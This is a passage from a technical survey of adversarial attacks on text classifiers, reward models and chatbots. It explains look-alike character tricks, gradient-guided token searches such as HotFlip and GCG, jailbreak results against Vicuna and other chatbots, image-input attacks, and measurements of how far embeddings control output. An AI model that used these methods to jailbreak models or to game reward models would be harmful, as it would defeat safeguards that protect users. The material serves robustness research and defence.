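Text does have one close counterpart to invisible pixel noise, which is replacing a character with one that looks the same on a screen but has a different numeric code. Software treats the Cyrillic letter "а" and the Latin "a" as unrelated, for instance, though they look alike. If someone puts the Cyrillic letter into "harmful", a reader sees the usual word, but the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) may break it into pieces that the model has rarely seen.

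Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used such tricks against commercial systems, including some from Microsoft and Google. TextAttack, a public library of attacks on text models, implements four kinds from their paper:

- look-alike letters, such as the Cyrillic "а"
- characters with no width, which take up no space on the screen
- control codes that make a screen show characters in a different order from the stored one
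- deletion codes, which hide a stored character when the text appears on a screen

These changes don't alter the meaning for a reader, because the displayed text stays the same. But a developer can undo most of them with normalization, which converts text to a standard form before tokenization by deleting invisible characters and control codes and replacing look-alikes with ordinary letters. Boucher and colleagues conclude that text systems need such input cleaning, as ordinary software does, and their website offers a tool that finds these characters in a string.

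Normalization works well because the suspect codes form a known list, and ordinary English text hardly needs any of them. Pixel noise is much harder to remove because it consists of the same brightness values as the picture, and a filter that removes the noise also tends to remove detail. However, the standard Unicode procedure leaves Cyrillic letters as they are, so a developer needs a separate table of look-alikes. A system that serves many languages also can't delete every unusual character, because Russian needs Cyrillic and Persian spelling uses a zero-width character.

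Dyrmishi and colleagues left visible misspellings out of their survey on the grounds that people notice them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them.

### When the score should change

Suppose a value model scores descriptions of actions from 0 (wrong) to 100 (good), and gives 90 to "giving a child the medicine her doctor prescribed". If someone changes "prescribed" to "forbade", the score falls to 10. This large drop from a one-word edit is correct, because the sentence now describes a dangerous act.

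Changing "child" to "kid" instead leaves the act the same, so the score should stay close to 90. If it falls to 35, the model has made an error of oversensitivity, in which the score changes although nothing relevant did. The "film" and "films" example is an error of this kind.

Zhang and colleagues describe the condition that separates the two cases, which is that an attack must not change what the output should be. If the correct output changes along with the model's, the attack fails. They found that few of the attacks they surveyed took this into account. Keeping the change within ε largely meets the condition for images, but with text someone has to judge each edit. An automatic test that counts every changed verdict as an error would wrongly include the model's changed verdict on the "forbade" edit.

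The opposite error is insensitivity, where the score stays the same despite a change that matters. An example is a model that still gives 88 after "prescribed" has become "forbade". The usual attacks can't detect this error because they search for edits that change the output. A test for insensitivity has to make an edit that should change the score and check whether it does.

*YESciEval* (2025) runs such a test on language models that grade answers to scientific questions. The researchers damaged the answers, from subtly to severely, so that a low grade was certain to be right. One grader, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had roughly agreed with people on the undamaged answers, but it graded both the subtly and the severely damaged ones too generously.

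Either error can lead an optimizer to a bad answer. Oversensitivity lets it raise a bad answer's score by changing words that don't affect quality. With insensitivity, a good answer can become bad without losing its score. If a reward model gives the same score to an answer that recommends 5 milligrams of a drug and one that recommends 50, training on that score does not favour the correct dose. An ordinary slip by the language model is enough to cause this failure, even without a clever search.

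Reducing one error can make the other worse. A developer might train a value model to keep its score steady when a supposed synonym replaces a word. If the synonym list is as poor as those Chiang and Lee examined, this training also teaches the model to ignore some changes that should affect its score.

### Attackers with nothing to hide

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that many real attackers don't need their edits to look harmless, unlike the attackers discussed so far. Someone sending an abusive message has to fool the filter and keep the message understandable to its recipients, but it doesn't matter if anyone notices the edits. In one real case, the sender put a space inside a swear word and added "peace peace peace" at the end. A synonym attack on the same message changed "toaster" to "wassailer".

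Among an attacker's aims, Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the filter, keeping the intended meaning and using few queries above making small edits and writing fluently. They built a simple attack out of typing tricks and distracting words, and had people rate how well it and several established attacks kept the intended meaning. On toxic messages, its crude, obvious edits scored 1.98 out of 2, compared with 0.87 for TextFooler and 0.35 for an attack that uses BERT to choose replacements, both of which are designed to make edits that pass unnoticed.

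Although their method didn't have to disguise its edits, it got only 1% and 7% of messages past the filter in two collections of spam, compared with 72% and 64% in two collections of toxic messages.

Tonni and colleagues reply that some attackers have to convince people. A fake review must get past a filter and then persuade customers, and a phishing email has to look plausible to its target. Chen and colleagues agree that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. The two groups disagree mostly about which attackers matter, which for value models depends on who is optimizing. A student who alters an essay to fool an automatic grader, for example, has to keep it presentable if a teacher may also read it.

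A language model in reinforcement learning doesn't have to preserve an existing text. It writes its answers from scratch and can earn reward for text that no reader would accept. The damage an edit does to meaning, correctness or naturalness therefore limits an attacker who must preserve a given text, but not a search for the highest score.

Every altered text that Dyrmishi and colleagues used in their survey had changed the classifier's verdict. People still gave the original label about 72% of the time, so by their judgment the classifier was wrong in those cases, however strange the text looked. Participants found 60% of the altered texts suspicious, which matters to an attacker who has to hide but doesn't make the classifier's verdict right. Likewise, the 5% to 15% success rate of the stricter TextFooler measures how often a search found an edit that fooled the model and met the stricter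 constraints. An optimizer can also use edits that don't meet them.

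## How an attacker searches over tokens

Suppose an attacker tries to raise a model's score by writing 20 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000. The attacker has 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible strings to choose from, far more than any computer could test. But only 20 × 49,999 = 999,980 strings differ from a given one by a single token. Practical searches therefore start from some string and improve it a little at a time. They differ mainly in how they avoid testing a million swaps at every step.

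An attacker restricted to synonyms still can't test every combination. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris et al., 2020) counts (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions of a text that has W words and T substitutes for each. A 20-word text with ten substitutes per word has about 6.7 × 10^20 versions, which would take 21 million years to test at a million per second. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu et al., 2019) proves that finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time. However, the attacker only needs a text that scores high enough, which doesn't have to be the best one.

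### Why a gradient step rarely ends on a token

Projected gradient descent works on images because every step gives another image. With text, a step along the gradient almost always ends between token embeddings, because the embeddings are 50,000 isolated points in a space that often has thousands of dimensions.

When a gradient step lands between tokens, the attacker can move to the nearest one. After a short step, that is usually the original token, so the text doesn't change. A longer step changes the text, but the gradient is less reliable over that distance, as it is with images. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) compared six attacks on text classifiers. The only one whose success rate they classed as low replaces randomly chosen words with the words that best match the signs of the gradient.

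*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives an idea of how much restricting a search to tokens can lower its success rate. The study searched for 20 tokens that would make two small language models answer in German. Gradient steps on 20 freely adjustable embeddings did better than the search over real tokens, succeeding on 97% of prompts for one model and 93% for the other.

### Swaps ranked by the gradient

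An attacker can also use the gradient without moving along it. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use it to estimate what every possible swap would do to the score. Their search needs a text and a model whose internals the attacker can inspect. It runs the model once forward to get the score and once backward to get the gradient g at each position. The estimated gain from a swap is

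(e_new − e_old) · g,

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. With e_old = (1, 0), e_new = (0, 2) and g = (0.5, 1), the difference is (−1, 2) and the estimated gain is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5. A computer can work out all 999,980 estimates for a 20-token text after one forward and one backward pass, while measuring the gains exactly would take 999,980 forward passes.

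Looking up a token's embedding has no gradient, but an attacker can get one by replacing the lookup with a multiplication. *ADAPT* (2026), which introduces a method for finding texts that activate chosen parts of a language model, explains that multiplying the embedding table by a list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other gives the same result as the lookup.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on a classifier that reads news stories character by character. They let the search change up to 10% of the characters and kept the ten most promising versions at each step. The search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. Swapping whole words under strict rules for keeping the meaning was much harder. With one or two swaps, the search fooled a film-review classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had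 classified correctly.

Some of that difficulty comes from the rules, but some comes from the estimate itself, which extends the slope at the old token in a straight line to the new one. Suppose that along some line through the embedding space the score is 2x − x², and that the old token sits at x = 0, where the slope is 2. For a token at x = 0.5, the estimated gain is 1 and the true gain is 0.75, which is close enough. For a token at x = 3, the estimated gain is 6, but the score falls by 3. The search would rank this distant token first. Because the estimated gain grows with distance, the search tends to favour the tokens for which the estimate is least reliable.

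Even synonyms can lie far apart in embedding space, as Lei and colleagues point out. They compared three ways to attack a classifier on news articles, emails and business reviews, with up to 20% of the words open to replacement:

- Choosing replacements by the estimate alone succeeded on 3% to 13% of texts.
- Testing every replacement with the real model succeeded on 25% to 45%.
- Using the gradient only to pick five promising positions at a time, then testing combinations of replacements there, succeeded on 45% to 56% and took about a quarter of the time of testing everything.

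Part of the combined method's lead over full testing may be specific to this setup. The classifier's output contained random noise, and Lei and colleagues suggest that the gain from a single swap was often too small to distinguish from it.

Later methods also use the estimates to make a shortlist, then choose from it by running the model, so a bad estimate mostly just wastes a test. The best known is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from 2023. In its standard settings, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the best estimates at each position, draws 512 single swaps at random from this shortlist, runs the model on each and keeps the best one. Then it computes a new gradient and repeats.

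Testing candidates on the real model accounts for much of the search's success. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 token-search optimizers under the same compute limit. In the main comparison, the optimizers had to find input that would make a language model produce a set text. HotFlip, which doesn't test candidates on the model, came last by a clear margin. A method that shortlists candidates with random numbers instead of a gradient ranked about level with GCG. Its counterpart with a real gradient came first, so the gradient also helps.

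### Searching over probabilities

Another approach makes the problem continuous and returns to tokens at the end. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For 20 positions and 50,000 tokens, that makes a million adjustable numbers. The model receives a weighted average of embeddings at each position:

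e(π) = π₁e₁ + π₂e₂ + … + π_V e_V

Here π_j is the probability of token j, e_j is its embedding, and V is the vocabulary size. The score now changes smoothly with the probabilities, so ordinary gradient steps work. Guo and colleagues take 100 steps, averaging over ten random samples at each step. They then draw up to 100 texts from the final probabilities and stop when the model misclassifies one. The attack reduced the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%.

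An average of embeddings can score well even if none of the tokens in it does. Suppose the score is 1 − x², and the only two tokens are at x = −1 and x = 1. An equal mixture is at x = 0 and scores 1, but each token scores 0, so the gain disappears when the attacker picks one. Guo and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a kind of random noise that can put most of the weight on one token at a time. They draw several samples because some may still fail.

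The tokenizer can also weaken an attack, though this is a smaller problem. The search might choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", but when someone submits the word "juicy", the tokenizer may split it into "juic" and "y", which the search never tested. Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely undid an attack.

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) adjusts far fewer than a million numbers. A masked language model, trained to fill gaps in sentences, first lists likely replacements at each position. The search then adjusts two kinds of probability, one for whether to change a position and one for which replacement to use. At each step it draws 20 concrete texts, averages their gradients, updates the probabilities and moves any that break the constraints back into the allowed range, as projected gradient descent does with pixel values. On short film reviews, the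 attack fooled BERT 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.7% for Guo and colleagues' method and 56.1% for HotFlip. It took 3.7 seconds per text, about a third as long as Guo and colleagues' method. As with other word swaps, some of these edits will also have changed the right answer.

This approach is called relaxation, and it has done less well against newer and larger models. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's main comparison, two relaxation methods, including the one by Guo and colleagues, ranked below most of the other methods.

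### Greedy and beam search

Many attackers can see a model's scores but not its gradient. Their simplest option is greedy search, which tries every allowed token swap, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats. Beam search keeps the best few texts at each step instead of one, so a text that scores second-best now can still lead to the highest score later.

Greedy search takes many tests on long texts. With W words and T substitutes for each, a step takes up to W × T tests, and there can be up to W steps. Word ranking avoids most of these tests. The attacker deletes each word in turn to see how much the score changes, then goes through the words once in order of importance and picks the best substitute for each.

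Yoo and colleagues compared these searches under the same rules about which swaps to allow. The table shows their results for a BERT classifier of business reviews, with synonyms from WordNet. Particle swarm search, in the last row, keeps 60 altered texts at once and copies changes into them from the best ones found so far.

| Search | Success rate | Average model queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
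| Word ranking by deletion | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam, keeping 8 texts | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Searches that use more computation find more failures, but with quickly diminishing returns. The rules for which words count as substitutes matter more. Greedy search on the same classifier succeeded on 39.5% of reviews with one source of substitutes and 93.2% with another. TextFooler's success rate also fell sharply when Morris and colleagues required closer synonyms.

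A masked language model is a common source of substitutes because it can suggest words for every position in a single forward pass. The model narrows the 50,000 options at each position to a few dozen that fit the sentence. Guo and colleagues report that one such attack needed 213 queries per news story to reduce BERT's accuracy to 10.6%, while TextFooler needed 357 to reduce it to 12.6%. However, Chiang and Lee found that the suggestions can include antonyms.

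Harmless swaps have an exact definition for at least one kind of discrete input, DNA. DNA encodes proteins in groups of three letters, and several groups can stand for the same building block, so some changes to the DNA leave the protein the same. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) ran a beam search over such changes against a model that recognises mouse genes. Changing 9% to 10% of the letters reduced the model's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%. Discrete input alone therefore didn't protect this model, even with an alphabet of only four letters.

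### An example where greedy search fails

Methods that make one swap at a time can miss good combinations. Take a text with three positions and a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 strings. Each token adds a fixed amount to the score, depending on its position:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Position 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
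| Position 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

There is also a bonus of 20 if positions 1 and 2 both hold D.

Greedy search starts from AAA, which scores 0, and tests nine swaps. The best swap puts B in position 1 and gives BAA, which scores 3. The next two steps give BCA, which scores 5, and BCB, which scores 6. No single swap improves on BCB, so the search stops there. The highest-scoring string is DDB, which scores −1 − 1 + 1 + 20 = 19. To reach it from BCB, the search would first have to put a D in position 1 or position 2, which would lower the score to 2 or 3, respectively.

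Ranking swaps by the gradient doesn't help. While neither position holds D, the bonus doesn't affect the gradient, so the estimated gain from each D is −1, which is exactly right for a single swap.

Beam search can find the pair if it keeps enough strings. After one swap, DAA, ADA and AAC tie for the lowest score, −1, so the beam has to keep eight of the nine strings to be sure of including DAA or ADA. The next step then finds DDA, which scores 18.

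Relaxation also finds DDB. If every token starts with a probability of 1/4, D is worth −1 + 20/4 = 4 on average in each of the first two positions, more than the 3 for B in position 1 or the 2 for C in position 2. As D becomes more likely in one position, the bonus makes it more valuable in the other, so the search ends at DDB. This works because the vocabulary is tiny. With 50,000 tokens, each would start with a probability of 1/50,000, the bonus would add only 0.0004 to the value of D, and the search would move toward B and C, as greedy search does.

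Some optimizers change several positions at once and can find such pairs by chance. For example, one random search in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison starts by replacing blocks of four neighbouring tokens.

### When greedy search comes close to the best

Greedy search works well if changes don't reinforce one another as the two Ds do. Lei and colleagues made this precise. Let f(S) be the highest score an attacker can reach by changing only the positions in a set S. The function f is submodular if it has diminishing returns:

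f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y)

for any set X contained in a larger set Y, and any position i outside Y. In words, being allowed to change one more position helps less, or at least no more, when the attacker can already change many. The example above breaks this condition. Being allowed to change position 2 adds 2 to the best score if position 1 must stay as it is, but 15 if position 1 may change as well.

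If f is submodular, greedy search gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. Suppose the attacker may change m positions. At any stage, changing the m best positions together would close the whole remaining gap to the best score. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them would close at least 1/m of that gap alone, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e. With five changes, at most 0.8^5, or about 33%, remains.

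The guarantee covers the score, and 63% of the possible gain may not be enough to flip a verdict. The guarantee also assumes that the search can reselect the words at all its positions at every step, whereas most greedy attacks keep their earlier replacements.

Lei and colleagues proved that f is submodular for two simple kinds of text classifier. One is a convolutional network, which slides pattern detectors along the text and keeps only the strongest response of each. Once one word has triggered a detector strongly, another word that triggers it adds little, which explains the diminishing returns. The proof requires that the detectors' windows don't overlap, that no response counts against the target category, and that the attacker uses only replacements that don't weaken any response. The other is a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word. For this network, the proof requires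 a memory of a single number, positive weights, and a response that flattens as its input grows.

Real classifiers don't meet these conditions. The recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked had a memory of 512 numbers. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers, the type of network used in BERT and current language models, may still be approximately submodular. Their results offer some support, since keeping eight texts instead of one usually added only a few percentage points to the success rate. But a narrow beam misses combinations like DD just as greedy search does, so the small difference doesn't show that such combinations are rare.

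### Training a model to propose inputs

An attacker can also train a language model, the proposer, to write the inputs. The method is the same reinforcement learning that developers use to train a chatbot on a reward model, with the target model's score as the reward. In its basic form, the update rule is

change in parameters ∝ average of (score − baseline) × ∇ log p(text),

where p(text) is the probability that the proposer writes the text, and the baseline is usually the average score. The gradient here is with respect to the proposer's own parameters, which are continuous, so it doesn't matter that text is discrete. The target model only has to return a number.

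The update can only reinforce texts that the proposer has written. In the example above, a proposer that picks tokens at random puts D in both positions once in 16 tries on average. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would do so once in 2.5 billion. A trained language model's choices are far from random, so whether it ever produces a given failure depends on which texts it tends to write.

Ben-Tov and Sharif note that this training takes a lot of computation, but the trained proposer can then produce inputs for many cases. Prompting an existing language model for suggestions avoids the training but limits the search to texts that the model would write anyway. Yang and colleagues built an early trained proposer for classifiers, a small network that learns which words to replace and with what. They trained it mainly with gradients from the target model. It needed far fewer model evaluations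 than their greedy search but succeeded less often. The greedy search would need 2,826 evaluations to change five words in a film review of average length, with 326 to rank the review's 326 words and 500 to test a list of 500 replacements for each of the five.

### What the search costs

The table compares how many times typical runs use the target model. The figures for word ranking and beam search are the averages for business reviews given above.

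| Search | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent on an image, 20 steps | 20 | 20 |
| HotFlip, 5 swaps, keeping 10 texts | about 50 | about 50 |
| Word ranking | 238 | 0 |
| Relaxation, 100 steps with 10 samples each | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Beam search, keeping 8 texts | 9,674 | 0 |
| GCG, 500 steps with 512 candidates each | 256,500 | 500 |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computing as a forward pass. If it counts as two passes, word ranking uses about four times as many passes as the image attack, and GCG uses over 4,000 times as many. However, the tasks aren't equally hard. Flipping a review's label may take only a few swaps, while researchers mostly use GCG to make a language model produce a specific text. The runs are still practical. Ben-Tov and Sharif's version of GCG completed 500 steps against a model with 12 billion parameters in about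 an hour on one graphics processor. Tamber and colleagues' word-editing attacks on reward models tested up to 131,000 candidates, about half as many as a GCG run.

Recent work has made these searches more efficient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's backward pass with a learned prediction of the gradient, although in the standard settings most of the computation goes to testing candidates. Two other variants make small changes to GCG. One carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, and the other tests 128 candidates per step instead of 512, which leaves computation for more steps. Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran their 14 optimizers on four models that score how relevant a passage is to a search query. These two variants had the best average ranks, 2.48 and 2.31, ahead of GCG at 3.14, but the differences were not statistically significant.

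AI agents can now design such optimizers. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with access to more than 30 published methods wrote new ones, mostly by recombining parts of known methods and adjusting the settings. On a task of making language models output random tokens, the new methods reached about a tenth of the loss of the best earlier method after tuning. If such easy improvements remain, robustness results from older optimizers may soon be out of date.

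## One language model attacked through tokens and through continuous inputs

In the comparison of search compute, the image attack used 20 forward passes and the GCG run used 256,500. But the attacks also had different targets and goals, so we can't tell from this gap how much of the difficulty comes from the input being text. Measuring that requires attacking the same kind of model through both kinds of input, which two 2023 studies did with language models. Their models wrote text instead of scoring it, but the results partly apply to reward models, because a reward model is a language model with a different output layer.

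### A test that always has a solution

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried to make chatbots use abusive language. The attacker could choose 30 tokens in the user's message but couldn't change the marker after it, which opens the chatbot's turn. The researchers searched for these tokens with the relaxation method of Guo and colleagues, which adjusts probabilities over tokens, and with ARCA, a gradient-guided search that generalises HotFlip. Against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid harmful output, ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and relaxation in at most 1%.

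Either Vicuna was robust, or the searches were too weak to find its failures. To tell which, Carlini and colleagues built a set of problems they knew had solutions and checked whether the searches could solve them.

The researchers took short passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million random token strings in front of each, and recorded which token the language model GPT-2 produced next. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack", the likely next token is a closing bracket. The researchers chose the rarest token they had seen as the target and used each search to look for a string that produces it. They knew at least one such string existed because brute force had already found it.

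The attacker could use 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, depending on the test. The researchers then made the task easier by allowing up to ten times as many tokens as the known solution used. The table shows the share of tests that each method solved.

| Method | Same number of tokens | Twice as many | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 14.6% | 25.8% | 30.6% |
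| Relaxation | 3.1% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 9.5% |

So the better search missed a solution in almost nine out of ten tests, and in more than two out of three even with ten times as many tokens.

The researchers set the targets' frequency at about one in a million strings. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so about 2,500 of the 2.5 billion two-token strings would work. For strings of 20 tokens, the number of solutions would have 89 digits. Guessing 256,500 strings at random, as many as a GCG run tests, would find a solution about 23% of the time, twice as often as ARCA did with the original number of tokens.

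A text search can therefore fail as easily because the search is weak as because the model is robust. This also applies to value models. If a developer runs a token search against a reward model and finds nothing, that is little evidence of robustness unless the same search also finds failures the developer already knows about. The developer can plant such failures, or find some by brute force first, and either takes little effort compared with the search itself.

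Carlini and colleagues tested only GPT-2, because brute force on larger models would have taken too much computation. They expected attacks that fail on GPT-2 to do no better on chatbots, which are harder to attack. They also noted that the two searches work well on the tasks they were designed for, which don't involve controlling a model's output across intervening text that the attacker can't change.

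### The same chatbot with an image input

Some chatbots accept images as well as text. An encoder turns each image into a series of vectors, which the language model processes alongside its token embeddings. Carlini and colleagues attacked several of these chatbots through the image input. They started from random noise and ran projected gradient descent for up to 500 steps, raising the probability that the chatbot would begin its reply with a chosen abusive phrase.

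The image attack succeeded every time on every system, including Mini GPT-4, which passes its images to an unmodified copy of Vicuna. Setting that result beside the text attacks on Vicuna is therefore close to a controlled comparison. The best text search, using 30 tokens, made Vicuna abusive in 8% of cases.

The researchers set no meaningful limit on how much the picture could change, but small changes were enough. By Gaziv and colleagues' measure, the average change was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the other systems. If the pictures had the usual 150,528 values between 0 and 1, a change of size 3.9 spread evenly across them would move each by less than 3 steps out of 255.

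The attacker with the picture had two advantages over the one with 30 tokens: a usable gradient and vastly more possible inputs. This experiment can't separate their effects. A better text search might close the gap if the gradient explains it. But if the number of possible inputs explains it, even a perfect text search might fail, because no string of 30 tokens would have the same effect as the picture.

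### Their conjecture and what followed

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search could make an otherwise well-behaved chatbot produce harmful output. They reasoned that some input vectors make the language model misbehave and that existing text searches miss solutions known to exist.

The first reason is incomplete, because a picture may put the language model into a state that no string of tokens can reproduce. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) optimised freely adjustable vectors to stall a reasoning model, then replaced each vector with the nearest real token. The replacement usually moved the vector further than the attack could tolerate, and the attack stopped working. A successful attack on the embeddings therefore does not by itself show that an attack through tokens would work.

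Still, stronger token searches appeared within weeks of the conjecture and confirmed it for several chatbots. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested 20-token strings that GCG had optimised on two chatbots at once, Vicuna and Guanaco. The strings worked on 79% of harmful requests to Vicuna and 96% of those to Guanaco, but only 4% and 12% of the time on two chatbots not used in the search. Jain and colleagues concluded that the discreteness of text had been "only a temporary roadblock".

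They also found that part of the roadblock remained. By their estimate, GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. They note that one to five gradient computations can be enough to attack an image classifier, far fewer than the 20-step attack in the earlier comparison uses. When they set the search to find fluent text that also produced a harmful reply, it couldn't do both. As they put more weight on fluency, it soon did worse than making the harmful request with no attack. They would expect an image attack to satisfy two such goals easily.

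Two years later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) still describes gradient-guided token search as brittle, because the search has to turn its continuous estimates back into tokens. So the conjecture was right that such strings exist, but finding them still takes an attacker much more effort than attacking through continuous inputs.

### How many tokens one embedding controls

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) attacked one text model in two ways. He replaced input tokens in one attack, and in the other he left the tokens unchanged and added an arbitrary vector to their embeddings. Neither attack used an image encoder, so both targeted the same network.

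The attacker's task was to force the model to continue a random text with a target of random tokens, every one of them exactly right. The attack on embeddings used 300 gradient steps. For each model, Fort measured the longest target that the attack could force half the time, and found a simple rule:

t_max = κa

Here a is the number of input tokens whose embeddings the attacker controls, t_max is the length of the longest target, and κ (kappa) is the attack multiplier, the number of output tokens that a single embedding can determine. In Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, κ was 24.2, so an attacker who controls the embedding of one token can dictate the next 24 tokens.

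The vector also doesn't have to come right before the target. The attack was just as strong with up to 100 random tokens in between, and with 2,000, one embedding still controlled about 8 output tokens.

Fort explains κ by counting bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. An embedding consists of d numbers, each stored with p bits, so whoever controls it has dp bits to set. Picking one output token out of a vocabulary of V takes log₂ V bits, so κ output tokens take κ log₂ V bits. Let χ (chi), the attack resistance, be the number of input bits an attacker must control to fix one output bit. Then χ × κ log₂ V = dp, or

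κ = dp / (χ log₂ V).

For Pythia-70M, d is 512 and p is 16, which gives 8,192 bits per embedding. The vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so each output token takes 15.6 bits, and 24.2 tokens take about 378 bits. The attack resistance is 8,192 / 378, or 21.7.

If attack resistance were the same for all models, κ would grow in proportion to embedding size. The table gives some of Fort's measurements.

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per embedding (d) | Output tokens fixed by one embedding (κ) | Attack resistance (χ) |
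|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

Fort calls the attack resistance surprisingly constant, which is fair for the Pythia models, since they differ 40-fold in size. But the rule predicts little more than the order of magnitude. The largest Pythia model has a lower κ than the second largest despite its bigger embeddings, and Phi-1 is three times as resistant as Pythia-1.4B, though their embeddings are the same size.

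Experiments on a single model provide better support. Fort let the attacker change only a fraction f of the numbers in each embedding, or required one perturbation to force n different targets after n different texts. If the attacker's bits of control determine how long a target it can force, the first change should multiply the length of the longest target by f, and the second should divide it by n, so that t_max = κfa/n. Results for the 12 combinations he tried on Pythia-1.4B fell close to this line.

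### Bits of control against continuity

For the token attack, Fort used Pythia-70M again, with a context of 40 tokens. Fort searched the first few positions in order, trying every token in the vocabulary at each and keeping the best one. To succeed half the time, the attack needed about 12 tokens to force one target token, 17 to force two and 33 to force four. The average was 0.12 output tokens per input token, or about 8 input tokens for each output token.

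Controlling one embedding lets an attacker fix 24.2 tokens, while controlling one token lets the attacker fix 0.12, so control of the embedding is about 200 times as powerful. The bit count predicts a ratio of dp / log₂ V = 8,192 / 15.6, or about 525, which is 2.6 times too high. That is reasonably close for a crude theory that ignores how either attack works.

Attack resistance, the number of input bits an attacker must control to fix one output bit, was 21.7 for embeddings and 8.3 for tokens, so the token attack was more efficient per bit. Fort thinks this makes sense because the model was trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. In his view, text input protects a model mainly by giving the attacker fewer bits to control, and being discrete doesn't make those bits less effective.

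The first complication for this reading is that the bit count for embeddings is nominal. As Fort notes, a model probably doesn't respond to the last few bits of a 16-bit number. If only about 6 of the 16 bits mattered, the two resistances would be equal, as the theory predicts, but he had no independent measurement of how many do.

The token search was also greedy and made only one pass, and Carlini and colleagues showed how much such searches can miss. A better search would need fewer than 8 attack tokens per output token, but it would still need at least one on average, because *a* attack tokens can take only V^*a* values, too few to produce most targets longer than *a* tokens. A perfect token search would therefore give a ratio between 24 and 200, further from the predicted 525 than Fort's measurement. A perfect search over embeddings might raise the ratio again.

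The bit count doesn't measure how much compute an attack takes. To try every token at 12 positions, the search evaluated the model about 600,000 times, and it forced one output token half the time. The attack on the embedding forced 24 tokens with 300 gradient steps. So the number of bits may determine how much an attacker can control in principle, but continuous inputs let the attacker find that control with little compute. A value model that reads text gets some protection from the limited number of bits and some from the compute a search takes, though the second protection shrinks whenever someone invents a better search.

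### Measurements on newer models

Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards. Later work on text compression happens to repeat Fort's embedding experiment on larger models, because storing a text in one vector is the same task as finding a vector that forces a model to produce that text. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) placed one adjustable vector in front of a language model and optimised it until the model reproduced at least 99% of a chosen text's tokens correctly.

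A single vector was enough for Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce passages of 1,568 tokens from books. Random words are a cleaner test, because the model can guess part of a book without the vector. With random words, the limit was 792 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and 139 for Pythia-1.4B, which both studies tested. The Pythia limit is close to the 128 that Fort found with random tokens.

Kuratov and colleagues also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed. Dividing the number of bits in the vector by this figure gives the attack resistance of newer models. For Llama 3.1 8B and random words, the vector holds 65,536 bits (4,096 numbers of 16 bits each) and removed 4,541 bits of uncertainty, so the resistance is about 14.4. For Llama 3.2 1B, the same calculation gives 32,768 / 2,265, or 14.5. These newer models are no more resistant than Fort's, and the larger one is just as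 easy to control per bit as the smaller one. However, the method also affects the result. For Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, this calculation gives 25 to 30, whereas Fort's figures are 15 to 22.

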